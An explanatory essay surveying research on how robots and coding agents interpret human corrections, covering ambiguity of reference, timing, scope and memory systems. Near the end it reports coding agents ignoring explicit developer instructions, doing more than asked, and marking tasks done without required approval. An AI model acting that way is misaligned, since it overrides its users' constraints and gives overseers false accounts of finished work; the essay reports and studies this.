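Sometimes a person corrects a combination of features that would each be acceptable alone. Suppose every blue block needs a red one on top, and each tower may contain only one red block. If the agent puts a blue block on a tower that already has a red one, it hasn't yet broken either rule, but it can no longer satisfy both. Similarly, a person might accept a mug with no lid or a route over a laptop, but not both together. A learner that looks for a single faulty feature would attribute the correction to the mug or the route alone.

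In speech, stress would often show which rule the teacher meant. "Red blocks should be on *blue* blocks" suggests the first rule, and "*red* blocks should be on blue blocks" the second. Appelgren and Lascarides left stress out because speech recognisers did not reliably capture it. Stress can't be recovered from a transcript alone, which is a reason to keep the audio.

### Which object, and whose left

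The correction "the other one" is clear when there are two bowls on the table. With three bowls, the listener needs to know which ones the person was considering, and "one" might refer to a drawer or to the robot's other arm. The phrase depends on something earlier in the exchange, so a system that interprets each correction separately, as LILAC does, can't determine what it refers to.

Such references can also reduce ambiguity. In some of the tower experiments, the teacher could say "that is wrong for the same reason" or "that is not red either". From the first sentence, the agent learns that two mistakes broke the same rule, so it can use what it knows about one pair of blocks to interpret the other. When the hidden rules included both readings of a sentence about the same two colours, these references reduced the average number of corrections from 17.7 to 11.8. For other sets of rules,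 the benefit was less consistent.

Direction words depend on a frame of reference, the viewpoint or object that defines left, right, front and back. If a person sits opposite a robot, the person's left is the robot's right. If the person faces the desk from the robot's left-hand side, the person's left is straight ahead for the robot. A camera image adds another frame. If the camera is on the robot's wrist, the direction that "left" in the image refers to changes whenever the wrist turns. *Perspective-corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) gives an example in which one phrase refers to block A from the robot's perspective and block B from the person's.

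Policies get this wrong in practice. Besides the "middle bowl" errors in CorrectVLA's taxonomy, Kwon and colleagues describe a case in which "the back bowl" meant the bowl nearest the robot, but the policy took the one on the left.

Agreeing on the speaker's viewpoint doesn't remove the whole problem. A car has a front of its own, but a plain box doesn't, so speakers assign it one, and languages do so differently. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) lists three conventions. For a speaker who is facing the box, they work out as follows:

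| Convention | Example language | "In front of the box" | "To the left of the box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry over the speaker's own directions | Hausa | The far side | The speaker's left |
| Turn them by 180 degrees | Tamil | The near side | The speaker's right |
| Reverse only front and back | English | The near side | The speaker's left |

A robot that handles English correctly could therefore put a cup on the wrong side of the box for a speaker of Hausa or Tamil, even with a perfect translation of each word.

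The simplest remedy is to say whose left or right is meant. In *Robust Natural Language Processing* (2016), robots that see the same scene from different positions describe a block's path to each other with phrases such as "left of you" and "right of me". People rarely speak this carefully when they have to react quickly, such as when a mug is about to tip over. They can avoid the problem by naming an object instead of a side, since "away from the laptop" means the same direction wherever the speaker is sitting.

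The system can also show how it interpreted the words. *From Speech-to-Spatial* (2026) describes an augmented-reality system that turns a spoken reference to an object into visual guidance on that object. If a robot highlighted the bowl it was about to pick up, the person could catch a mistake before the arm moved.

An intervention log offers another way to find the frame of reference. If someone pushes the arm towards their own left while saying "left", the push shows whose left they meant. The robot could then try the same reading when that person next says "left" without pushing. Reusing a reading for the same person is safer than applying it to other people, because LILAC's users disagreed about whose point of view "tilt" and "rotate" referred to. A person may still switch frames when they move to another chair, so the log should also record where they were.

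### Which moment

A robot laying a table puts down a plate at 3 seconds and a cup at 6 seconds, then starts to move a fork towards its place. At 6.5 seconds the person says "not there". They could mean the cup, which the robot has just put down, or the place where the fork is heading. They could even mean the plate, which looked fine until the cup needed the same space.

If the person spoke after the usual delay of one or two seconds, they were reacting to something that happened between 4.5 and 5.5 seconds, when the arm was carrying the cup. But they may have spoken early because they could see where the fork was going.

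"Stop" also leaves unclear which action the person objects to, but the robot should halt in any case. It has to identify the wrong action only when it continues or learns from the episode. "Not there" is harder because the robot has to move something, and moving the wrong object would be a second mistake.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in the tower experiments, because the teacher always speaks immediately after the move that has to be undone. But the consequence of a mistake can still appear later than the mistake itself. When the agent puts a yellow block on the last available blue one, the tower may look acceptable, but a red block on the table will have nowhere to go. The teacher points at the red block, although the agent's mistake was placing the yellow one. A robot that took the gesture to mean "you have done something wrong with this block" would attribute the mistake to the wrong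 block.

Timing also affects what silence means. Appelgren and Lascarides tested an agent that treated the absence of a correction as approval of its latest move. With the pair of rules about the same two colours, the average number of corrections fell from 17.7 to 12.8. It fell only from 23.6 to 22.3 with two rules of mixed kinds, and from 38.3 to 35.5 with three. The researchers point out that a real teacher may be silent because they are slow to react or aren't paying attention. In the simulation, the agent waited for the teacher after every move. A robot that keeps moving would have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as approval, and which action it applies to.

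### How much

People who comment on a robot's movements often use comparative phrases such as "a bit slower", which specify what to change and in which direction but give little indication of how much. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to turn these phrases into evidence about what a person values.

Their system first has to learn what the sentences mean. It trains on pairs of recorded paths, A and B, each with a sentence that describes how B differs from A, such as "move faster". One neural network turns each path into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Training minimises

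−log sigmoid(ψ · (φB − φA))

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when ψ points in the same direction as the change from A to B. "Slower" then corresponds to a direction in the space of paths. These sentences say nothing about anyone's preferences. "Move faster" is a correct label for a pair in which B is faster, even if everyone would prefer A.

The system brings in preferences at the next stage. A person watches one path and says "slower". The system adds ψ to φ, which gives the numbers for an imaginary slower path, and assumes that the person would prefer that path to the one they saw:

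P(slower path preferred) = exp r(φ + ψ) / [exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ)]

Here r is the reward the system is learning, and training adjusts r to make this probability high. Yang and colleagues also use the fact that the person could have said something else. Someone who says "slower" rather than "farther from the stove" probably thinks slowing down would help more. So training also raises the reward of the slower path above the rewards of paths that other corrections would have produced.

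"Slower" places two constraints on the reward. r(φ + ψ) should be greater than r(φ), and greater than r(φ + ψ′) for a sentence ψ′ that the person didn't choose. This is more than a choice between two paths can convey, which is at most one bit. In the study with a real robot, a path could change in speed, distance from a pan, or how well the robot picked up a spoon. Each could change in two directions, so a sentence could select one of six changes and convey up to 2.6 bits.

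Neither constraint determines how slow the robot should be. Training keeps the length of ψ close to 1 for every sentence, so "a bit slower" and "much slower" seem to produce steps of about the same size. The original sentences in the training data, such as "move higher" and "move lower", also give a direction without an amount. If r is a weight v times slowness, for example, the probability above becomes sigmoid(v), which is 0.73 when v is 1 and 0.95 when v is 3. Training pushes v up, and the highest-scoring path is always the slowest one available. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for r, which can in principle represent a preferred speed in the middle, but the system needs further feedback to find it.

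A robot told to go "slower" can estimate how much slower if the person later corrects it in the opposite direction. Suppose it is moving at 30 centimetres per second when the person says "slower", and it then tries 10 and the person says "faster". The preferred speed is between the two. If the robot tries the midpoint each time, each further correction halves the range, from 20 to 10 to 5 centimetres per second. This takes several attempts, and it works only if the person's preference stays the same and they keep commenting on speed.

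On new pairs of paths and new sentences, the system matched the sentence to the direction of change 84.9 percent of the time in one simulator and 82.9 percent in another. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. When the researchers used sentences to improve a path step by step, without learning a reward, the paths got better but didn't reach the best possible score. Each step ignored the earlier ones, so the robot could get stuck alternating between good paths.

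Ten people then tried the system on a real arm that took a spoon from its hook above a pan. On average, they rated learning from sentences 23.9 percent higher than learning from choices between two paths. Each sentence also took them 11.3 percent less time than each choice, including typing, partly because they had to watch only one path. Nine of the ten found the sentences time-efficient, but they were somewhat more likely to call the choices convenient.

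The robot can also choose which path to show. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), it picks the path for which the person's response should reveal the most about the reward. This raised subjective scores by an average of 8.31 percent compared with showing paths at random. Choosing paths this way makes each sentence from the person more useful, but "slower" still doesn't specify how much slower.

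Kwon and colleagues suggest that comparative feedback could replace their hand-set ranges for "slightly", "more" and "much". This would probably require training sentences that distinguish small changes from large ones. The vagueness of "a bit more" matters less when the person also has a hand on the arm or, as with LILAC, on a joystick.

### Which reason

Even if a robot correctly interprets the object, side, moment and amount, it may not identify why the person wanted the change. Yang and colleagues told participants that something was cooking in the pan and that the robot should avoid it for safety. The sample correction was "avoid the pan better", which leaves out the cooking. A robot that learned to value distance from the pan would keep avoiding the pan even when it was cold and empty.

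The difference shows up only in a new scene. Suppose a person says "move left" as an arm carries a full mug over an open laptop. They may be worried about a spill, or the arm may be blocking their view of the screen. Either way, moving left is the right response, but later the two reasons call for different actions:

| New scene, with the laptop in the same place | If the reason was a possible spill | If the reason was the blocked view | If the robot learned only "move left" |
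|---|---|---|---|
| Empty mug, person reading the screen | Go straight | Move left | Move left |
| Full mug, laptop closed | Move left | Go straight | Move left |
| Empty mug, laptop closed | Go straight | Go straight | Move left |

The plain command is never dangerous in the cases in this table, but it causes needless detours. If someone moved the laptop to the left-hand end of the desk, the same command would send a full mug over the laptop.

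*Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) gives the example of wiping a table. Marker takes quick, firm strokes to remove, but the same strokes would scatter almonds. If a robot wipes almonds too hard, the teacher might say "no, gently" without saying that the almonds are the reason.

Their experiment replaces the substances with coloured shapes. When the agent treats a red square too slowly, the teacher may say "no, do it quickly". That fits three rules: be quick with red things, with squares, or only with red squares. The agent keeps two counts for each rule, α for evidence in favour and β for evidence against, and takes α/(α + β) as its belief. Here is how a made-up series of attempts would change the beliefs if every count started at 1 and the agent recognised all colours and shapes:

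| What happens | Red things | Squares | Red squares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, done slowly: "no, do it quickly" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red circle, done slowly: "yes" | 2/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Blue square, done slowly: "no, do it quickly" | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The first correction supports all three rules equally. Only the later scenes, in which colour and shape come apart, make "squares" the most likely.

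In one version of the experiment, the teacher always stated the full rule, as in "no, when you see red squares do it gently and slowly". The agent made an average of 5 mistakes in 100 attempts, compared with 10 for an agent that learned only from "yes" and "no". In the other version, the teacher stated half the rules only partially, and the averages were 11 and 16. This version was also harder for an agent that acted at random, which made 31 mistakes, compared with 16 in the first version, so the increase from 5 to 11 cannot be attributed to the missing context alone. Within each version, the longer corrections helped, although there were only five trials.

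Appelgren and Lascarides describe the full correction as one that expresses a reason. It names the conditions under which a command applies, which is often what a robot needs most. But "be gentle with almonds" doesn't include the explanation that they might scatter, and a robot would need to know that to be gentle with rice too. In their 2020 paper, they deliberately leave out explanations of why a rule exists. They use rules that look arbitrary, like some on a production line, and for such rules the condition may be all there is to learn.

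### When to ask

The agent in the wiping experiment could have asked what the teacher meant, but the researchers had it wait for more evidence. Waiting costs the person more corrections, while asking costs them an interruption. Decision theory compares the two through the value of information, which is how much better the robot expects to do if it hears the answer before choosing:

value of asking = expected result with the answer − expected result of the best choice without it

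The robot should ask if this is greater than the cost of the interruption. Suppose it is carrying a mug past the closed laptop and doesn't know which reason lay behind "move left". The detour costs 2 units of time. Going straight costs nothing if the reason was the blocked view, but has an expected cost of 20 if the person fears a spill and the mug is full, or 3 if it is nearly empty. These numbers are made up:

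| Chance that the reason was a spill | Expected cost of going straight if so | Best choice without asking | Its expected cost | Expected cost after hearing the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | Detour | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 3 | Go straight | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 20 | Detour | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

If an interruption carries a penalty of 1, the robot should ask only in the first case. It is equally unsure of the reason in the second, but less is at stake. Under a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80 percent sure", it would ask in both. If the answer would also help on later trips, asking is worth more than the table shows.

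In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to agents built on language models. They object to confidence thresholds because developers must tune them for each task and some thresholds don't account for the stakes. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Its largest advantage was 1.36 points of utility, in settings where asking a question carried a high penalty. None of these tasks involved a robot, whose hesitation would also have physical consequences.

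A robot can also act on its best guess and let the person correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this option, which it says earlier work on clarification had neglected. Its assistant compares the benefit of asking first with the benefit of acting, given that the user may correct it afterwards. The assistant did better on tasks than the alternatives, matched users' preferences more closely, and asked fewer questions. One alternative chose questions by how much information they would provide, which can be a poor guide because an answer may remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do.

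Acting before asking makes sense when a mistake is easy to reverse. If the robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf, the person can say so and the robot can move it. It makes much less sense when the robot is holding a full mug above a laptop. Relying on corrections also affects what the robot learns, because the person will probably respond to a mistake with another command. If the robot asks a question instead, it can ask for the reason.

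The cost of an interruption depends on more than the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts each question and adds a surcharge for the effort it demands and another for how avoidable it was. A language model scores the question's value v, and the avoidability cost is 1 − v/10 before weighting. A question with a value of 8 therefore adds 0.2, and one with a value of 3 adds 0.7. The overall score is

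utility = task reward − λ × attention cost

where λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. Two people could reasonably want different settings for λ, and the same person might want a higher one during a phone call.

When one person supervises several tasks, a question about one takes attention that another may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this case and notes that an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Software agents often can, but a robot arm holding a full mug might first have to put it down somewhere safe, so the same question can be more disruptive in the middle of a movement than before it.

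*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research on people at work, which found that the timing of an interruption affected the outcome of a task and that people needed time to recover from badly timed ones. The paper argues that theories of clarification predict that timing matters, but that earlier work hadn't measured its effect for agents on long tasks.

Just after a correction may be a good time to ask why the person stepped in, because they are already watching the robot and remember the reason. But they may also be busy, for example holding the arm while trying to save a cup of coffee. It would be sensible for the robot to obey the command, wait until nothing is at risk and then ask. If it waits until the end of the day, the person may have to reconstruct the reason and could make one up.

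The robot's question should fit the kind of ambiguity. Kwon and colleagues suggest that their taxonomy shows whether to ask for a target, a plan, or, if the robot already has both right, an amount. To find the reason behind "move left", the robot could ask "why?" or "is it because of the laptop?" The second question is quicker to answer, but it suggests a reason, and a busy person may agree because it is close enough. A log should keep the question with the answer, so that a "yes" to the robot's guess doesn't later look like a reason the person gave unprompted.

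## One occasion or a standing rule

After a robot interprets a correction, it still has to determine how long to apply it. The person may want the change for this movement, for this object or from now on, and they seldom say which.

Suppose a robot picks up a tall vase of flowers by the neck, and the person says "hold it lower". The words cover one grasp. If the person says "hold it lower, it is top-heavy", the robot also gets a condition that it can check on other objects. Here is how it would grip four objects later, under different readings of the correction:

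| Later object | This grasp only | This vase, always | All vases | Anything top-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same vase with flowers | As usual | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| The same vase, empty and stable | As usual | Lower | Lower | As usual |
| A squat vase | As usual | As usual | Lower | As usual |
| A lamp with a heavy shade | As usual | As usual | As usual | Lower |

Given the reason, the correction also applies to a lamp that nobody mentioned, but not to the same vase once the flowers are gone. A reason can also limit a correction to one occasion. "Hold it lower, I can't see the screen" contains the same command, but it should no longer apply once the person leaves the desk.

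Without a reason, the robot has to bet on how often the correction will apply. Let p be the share of later tasks in which the person would want the lower grip, f the cost of forgetting it when they do, and c the cost of using it when they don't. Applying the correction everywhere is better than forgetting it if

p > c / (c + f)

Suppose six of the next 20 tasks involve top-heavy objects, so p is 0.3. If f is 4 and c is 1, the threshold is 0.2, and the robot should apply the correction everywhere, for a total penalty of 14 instead of the 24 it would incur by forgetting. If c were 3, the threshold would be 0.43 and forgetting would give the lower penalty. A robot that applied the correction only to objects it identified as top-heavy would do better in both cases. Even if it missed one of the six top-heavy objects and wrongly flagged two of the other 14, its total penalty would be 6 in the first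 case and 10 in the second.

### Sorting corrections by kind

DROC, the system by Zha and colleagues, leaves the decision about scope to GPT-4. It handles a correction in four steps:

1. GPT-4 decides whether the correction concerns the plan or a movement. For a movement, it also decides whether the words depend on the last exchange ("Keep going"), the first one ("Now you can continue") or neither.
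2. It rewrites the plan or the robot's code, and the robot tries again until the user is satisfied.
3. When the robot has finished a skill or a plan, GPT-4 reads the whole exchange. It first works out what kinds of knowledge could help with similar tasks, then extracts their values and stores them under the task's name.
4. For a new task, GPT-4 picks out stored tasks with a similar meaning. The system then compares images of the objects and uses the entry whose object looks most similar.

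How widely an entry applies depends on the kind of knowledge it holds. DROC can retrieve a user's preference for milk over Coke, or a limit on what the robot can do, for any task. It reuses a gripper position or the distance to pull a drawer only when the task and the object are similar. The images matter because two tasks can both be described as opening a drawer even though one drawer has a knob and the other has a horizontal handle, which need different grips.

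On five tabletop tasks, DROC needed less than half as many corrections in the first round as Code as Policies, an earlier system that treats each correction as a new instruction and stores nothing. After two rounds with different objects and positions, DROC needed few or none. Memory explains only part of the first-round result, because DROC also uses the context of a correction to interpret it. Three of the researchers gave the corrections, and they knew what the system could follow.

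A second test isolated the extraction step. The comparison system saved whole plans and retrieved them without extracting anything. These are the average numbers of corrections on a new but related task:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | DROC | Saved plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | Stationery goes in the white drawer | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feasibility | The robot has one hand | 0.67 | 1.33 |
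| Common sense | Clothes of the same type go together | 0 | 1.5 |
| Scene | The white shelf is full | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each scenario had only three trials, but DROC needed fewer corrections for every kind of knowledge. The examples also differ in how long they should last. The robot will have one hand until someone rebuilds it, but the white shelf is full only until someone removes a book. DROC updates its record of the objects after its own actions and after corrections, so it could keep avoiding a shelf that a person had emptied.

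Whether the robot applied the vase correction to the lamp would depend largely on what GPT-4 stored. The robot could use a general constraint about top-heavy objects for both, but it probably wouldn't retrieve a gripper position stored for the vase, because the lamp has a different name and looks different. The person's stated reason makes GPT-4 more likely to store the general constraint, although Zha and colleagues didn't compare corrections with and without reasons.

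### Pooling corrections from many people

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collects corrections from 20 people in a shared memory, or skillbook. The participants watched a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks, such as making toast or emptying a fridge, and could stop it at any time to give feedback in their own words. They gave 224 pieces of feedback, which the system, MEMO, uses to write code for tasks that nobody has corrected.

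A language model first paraphrases each correction to remove details that apply only to that task. An instruction to place the gripper at (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) to grab a handle might become "move to the door handle". The system files the result under the action and the objects involved. When the robot completes a step successfully, the system also stores the code, with variables in place of specific positions.

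To find entries for a new step, MEMO compares the new action and objects with the stored ones:

score = [λ₁ × action similarity + λ₂ × object similarity] / (λ₁ + λ₂)

The two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, affect how a correction spreads. Suppose the robot is about to open a cabinet and has two entries to choose from, with made-up similarities:

| Stored entry | Action similarity | Object similarity | Score with equal weights | Score with λ₁ three times λ₂ |
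|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the toaster | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Close the cabinet | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

With equal weights, the robot looks first at what people told it about closing the cabinet. When the action has more weight, it looks first at what they told it about opening the toaster, which is probably more useful.

The score doesn't use the reason for a correction, so a note about gripping a top-heavy vase would score poorly when the robot reached for a lamp. MEMO partly remedies this by having the language model also identify general lessons, which it stores under a key shared by all tasks. In one example, a user says "you hit the table while you were moving", and the model derives a rule about staying at a safe height above the table, even though the user gave no command.

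Finally, the system groups entries with the same key while the robot is idle, and a language model merges them. The model removes repetition and any advice that conflicts with code that has worked.

Christie and colleagues tested MEMO on five new tasks. In simulation, with no feedback on those tasks, it succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent when they left out the merging step. A version of DROC with the same feedback did worse, although the paper gives its success rate as 28 percent in one place and 40 percent in another. On a real arm, people could give up to five corrections per attempt:

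| System | Success on the real arm | Average corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without merging | 84% | 2.2 |
| DROC version | 60% | 2.76 |

All the feedback in the skillbook came from simulation, so the lessons transferred not only to new tasks but also to a real robot. Merging made less difference to success here, probably because people could correct the robot again when its memory was poor.

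The simulated tests also show that wrongly generalised corrections can be worse than no corrections. The robot poured from a can successfully every time with the merged skillbook but only 40 percent of the time without merging, which was worse than several systems with less to draw on. Christie and colleagues inspected the skillbook and found that merging had removed entries unrelated to pouring that the system might otherwise have retrieved.

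Discarding advice that conflicts with successful code is riskier when the advice expresses a preference. If a robot has carried ten top-heavy vases by the neck without dropping one, its stored code counts as successful, so "hold it lower" could be discarded even though the person may have seen the vase wobble each time. Pooling corrections from 20 people has a similar problem, because one user's preference can look like a mistake when most of the others want something else. A stated reason would help distinguish a danger to anyone's vase, such as "it nearly tipped," from a personal taste, such as "I like to see the flowers."

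### Skill files with a written condition

A system can also record when each lesson applies. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain et al., 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes programs for a robot arm. When a program fails, the user says what to change. The model compares this correction with a record of what the program did, rewrites the program, and saves the lesson as a short skill file. Each file can include when to use the skill, how to carry it out and what to watch for.

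In the published example, the robot was putting a box of pasta on a shelf. The user told it to keep moving down until the box touched the shelf, and not to let go if the box was high enough to fall. The resulting file applies to any grasped object and any surface whose exact height is uncertain, including tables and trays. It has the robot lower the object until it feels a force of about 5 newtons, then open the gripper.

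This generalizes a lot from one box of pasta, but it seems mostly right. The user had mentioned the danger of a fall, which applies equally to a cup or a book. But nobody had said how hard to press, and 5 newtons is roughly the weight of half a kilogram. The file has a slightly higher suggested threshold for soft surfaces and no exception for fragile objects, so a paper cup might buckle.

ARCHITECT loads every file before writing a program, and the model then determines which ones apply. A search could miss a useful lesson because its object has the wrong name. Loading every file avoids this, but the text grows with every correction. Christie and colleagues chose to retrieve only some entries because language models tend to do worse with longer inputs.

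Chen and colleagues tested the skill files with six participants. The first task was to stand a cup on a table, and the second was to stand a pasta box on a shelf. Each participant went through six conditions, which varied whether they could give corrections and whether the robot had skill files. With files from the participant's earlier session, the average number of requests for a correction fell from 4.67 per trial to 0.83, and three participants didn't have to give any corrections.

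The researchers also had the robot attempt the second task without anyone correcting it. It failed for all six participants without skill files, but succeeded for four of them with files from the first task. With those files, it succeeded for all three participants who had given more than one correction on the first task, but for only one of the three who had given a single correction. With only six participants, this is weak evidence that a skill library needs several corrections before it becomes useful.

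Both tasks require a secure grip and a gentle release, so the study shows that the robot can apply lessons to a new object, but not that it stops applying them where they don't fit. Testing this would require a third task that resembles the first two but calls for the opposite behaviour, such as dropping a bean bag into a bin from above.

A separate benchmark compared corrections from an expert with corrections from a vision-language model. Averaged over eight tasks, the final programs succeeded 81 percent of the time with the expert's corrections and 38 percent with the model's. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people's physical intuition, and give the example "close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip". The reason in that correction suggests which other objects need a slow grip. The benchmark didn't test whether the robot would have learned less from "close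 the gripper slowly" alone.

### Leaving the explanation open

If the person says only "hold it lower", a skill file may still state that top-heavy objects need a low grip, without marking this as the model's guess.

*Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious format. Its system, LEXP, lets a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, control a two-armed robot and keeps lessons from one attempt to the next. Each lesson is stored with the conditions where it applies, the records that support it, and its limitations or unresolved explanations. New evidence can change a lesson, and when a lesson conflicts with what the cameras show, the system relies on the cameras.

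LEXP's lessons come from the robot's own attempts, but the format would suit corrections too. This is how the two versions of the vase correction might look:

| Field | "Hold it lower" | "Hold it lower, it is top-heavy" |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | This vase with flowers in it | Objects with most of their weight near the top |
| Evidence | One correction, at the moment of lifting | The same correction, with a stated reason |
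| Still open | Balance, a fragile neck or a blocked view | How top-heavy an object has to be |

With the first entry, the robot could use a lower grip on the same vase and ask before extending the rule to a lamp. If the person later corrected its grip on the lamp too, the fragile neck would become a less likely explanation.

LEXP completed 23 of 36 trials on 12 tasks, compared with 19 when the model had a history of recent actions and results but no stored lessons, and two when it had neither. The difference between 23 and 19 could easily be chance. On three of the tasks, removing the stored lessons reduced successes from seven out of nine to three. That drop is more suggestive, but the sample is still small. None of these tests isolates the value of recording open explanations.

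The benefit of a record of past attempts also depends on the model. On three tasks that involved picking up small objects, a history of previous actions raised Astra's successes from zero to eight out of nine and Opus 5.5's from zero to four, but Sol 5.6's fell from one to zero.

### Why people interrupt coding agents

People correct coding agents in writing and in large numbers, so there is far more data on why they do it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude sorted them by reason, and the most common were these:

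| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| Supplying missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The first category comes closest to a count of hidden cues in typed form, meaning facts that the user knew and the agent didn't. But it combines missing context with corrections of all kinds. An agent told "You're editing the wrong file" might have been able to find that out by itself, while it may have had no way to learn from the code that "the client still runs the old version." The share of corrections that only supplied missing context is unknown.

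More than a third of the interruptions fall into the last four categories, and many of those reveal little about how to do the task better. A system that learned a rule from every interruption would learn false rules from users who interrupted only because they wanted to run the next test themselves.

Experience also changes what an interruption means. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent. Experienced users also let Claude work without approving each action about twice as often as new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. If so, a new user who doesn't interrupt has often explicitly approved the action, while an experienced user may only have seen nothing wrong enough to stop.

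In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57 percent reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed. They stepped in mainly when the output departed from the task's intent, scope or direction.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for causes in what developers typed. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work, in 20,574 sessions. An episode could have more than one cause:

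| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The log doesn't show the cause | 26.9% |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent did more than the developer had asked | 9.5% |
| The agent lost track of something from earlier | 4.3% |
| A default habit overrode an explicit constraint | 2.4% |

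The third row is another rough measure of missing context. In one example, a developer wanted buttons for moving between pages but asked only for pagination, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. The developer's correction supplied the missing detail. The cause labels are fairly uncertain, since GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts' labels only 72 percent of the time.

More than a quarter of the episodes had no identifiable cause, even with the full text of the conversation. Tang and colleagues propose recording the state of the project alongside the words. Robot logs usually have the opposite problem, recording the state but not the words.

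### Standing rules that don't hold

The largest cause in this data is that the agent didn't follow a clear instruction the developer had already given, which has little to do with guessing a correction's scope. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval that the developer required, even after repeated objections. Such a correction adds no new fact about what the developer wants, but it does show that the rule still applies, and an agent could use that to give the rule more weight.

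Problems also tended to persist across sessions. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had a 51.9 percent chance of containing one, compared with 33.6 percent after a session with none. Agents may be failing to carry corrections over, but bad sessions would cluster even if agents carried over every correction, because some projects are harder than others and some developers object more readily.

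Over the 15 months to April 2026, such episodes became less frequent per message, but a growing share of them were violations of explicit constraints. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than it rewards following a developer's rules, because working code is easier to measure.

A reason might make a rule easier to keep, or at least easier to apply in cases the rule doesn't mention. Suppose a developer types "don't use that library". If the reason is the library's licence, the rule probably covers every project at the company. If the reason is that the project already has its own code for the job, the rule covers only this project. If the reason is that the library's server is down, the rule covers only this afternoon. The agent can often check the reason by reading the licence or looking for the existing code. A robot that is told a vase is top-heavy would find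 the reason harder to check.

### Learning from edits and follow-up messages

Developers also correct agents without typing to them. According to *SWE-chat*, developers committed (saved to the project's history) only 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote, and deleted about 30 percent. A deletion, like a silent push, doesn't show the reason for the correction. The code may have been wrong, unnecessary or too long.

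A follow-up message can distinguish these cases. In the same data, people interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7 percent by typing a correction, a rejection or a report of a failure after it had finished. Most written feedback therefore arrives after the developer has had time to look at the result.

One way to learn from such messages is to let a model try again with the criticism in front of it, then train it to do as well without the criticism. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, did this with models that imitate people in conversation. The model produces an answer, a judge scores it and writes a critique, and the model produces a second answer after reading the critique. Training then compares all the answers to the same prompt through

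advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3.

The trained model averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for a model trained on scores alone and 0.533 before training. This is some evidence that written feedback can teach a model more than a score does. The judge was another language model, though, and its critiques were longer and more regular than most users' messages. The method also changes the model's weights, so every piece of feedback becomes a lasting habit. It leaves no entry to inspect and no record of when the model should drop the habit.

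Researchers testing how agents respond to corrections during a task need users who react to what the agent does. The *SWE-chat* paper describes two benchmarks built with its data, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, which use simulated users. This makes the tests repeatable, but the reason behind a simulated correction comes from the simulator's model or instructions. Simulated users are therefore better for testing whether an agent uses a reason than for showing how often real people would give one.

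### Typed and spoken corrections

A person typing a correction can paste in the faulty line, name the file and explain the problem in a paragraph. Names in a codebase also stay the same, so an agent can look up the same function a month later. A spoken correction such as "no, go higher" depends on where the robot's arm was at the time, so it means very little without the images and movements from that moment.

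Some of this difference comes from timing. ARCHITECT's users could give corrections after an attempt had failed, and the one about the pasta box is two sentences long. Someone watching a vase tip over has time for just a word or two, and a developer who hits the stop key while an agent is deleting files may type only "wait".

Software agents can also ask about scope more easily, for example "Only here, or in all your projects?" In the survey of developers, 57 percent wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Findings differ on how often agents ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat*, which covers a smaller group of open-source developers, Claude Code asked in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than the developers interrupted it.
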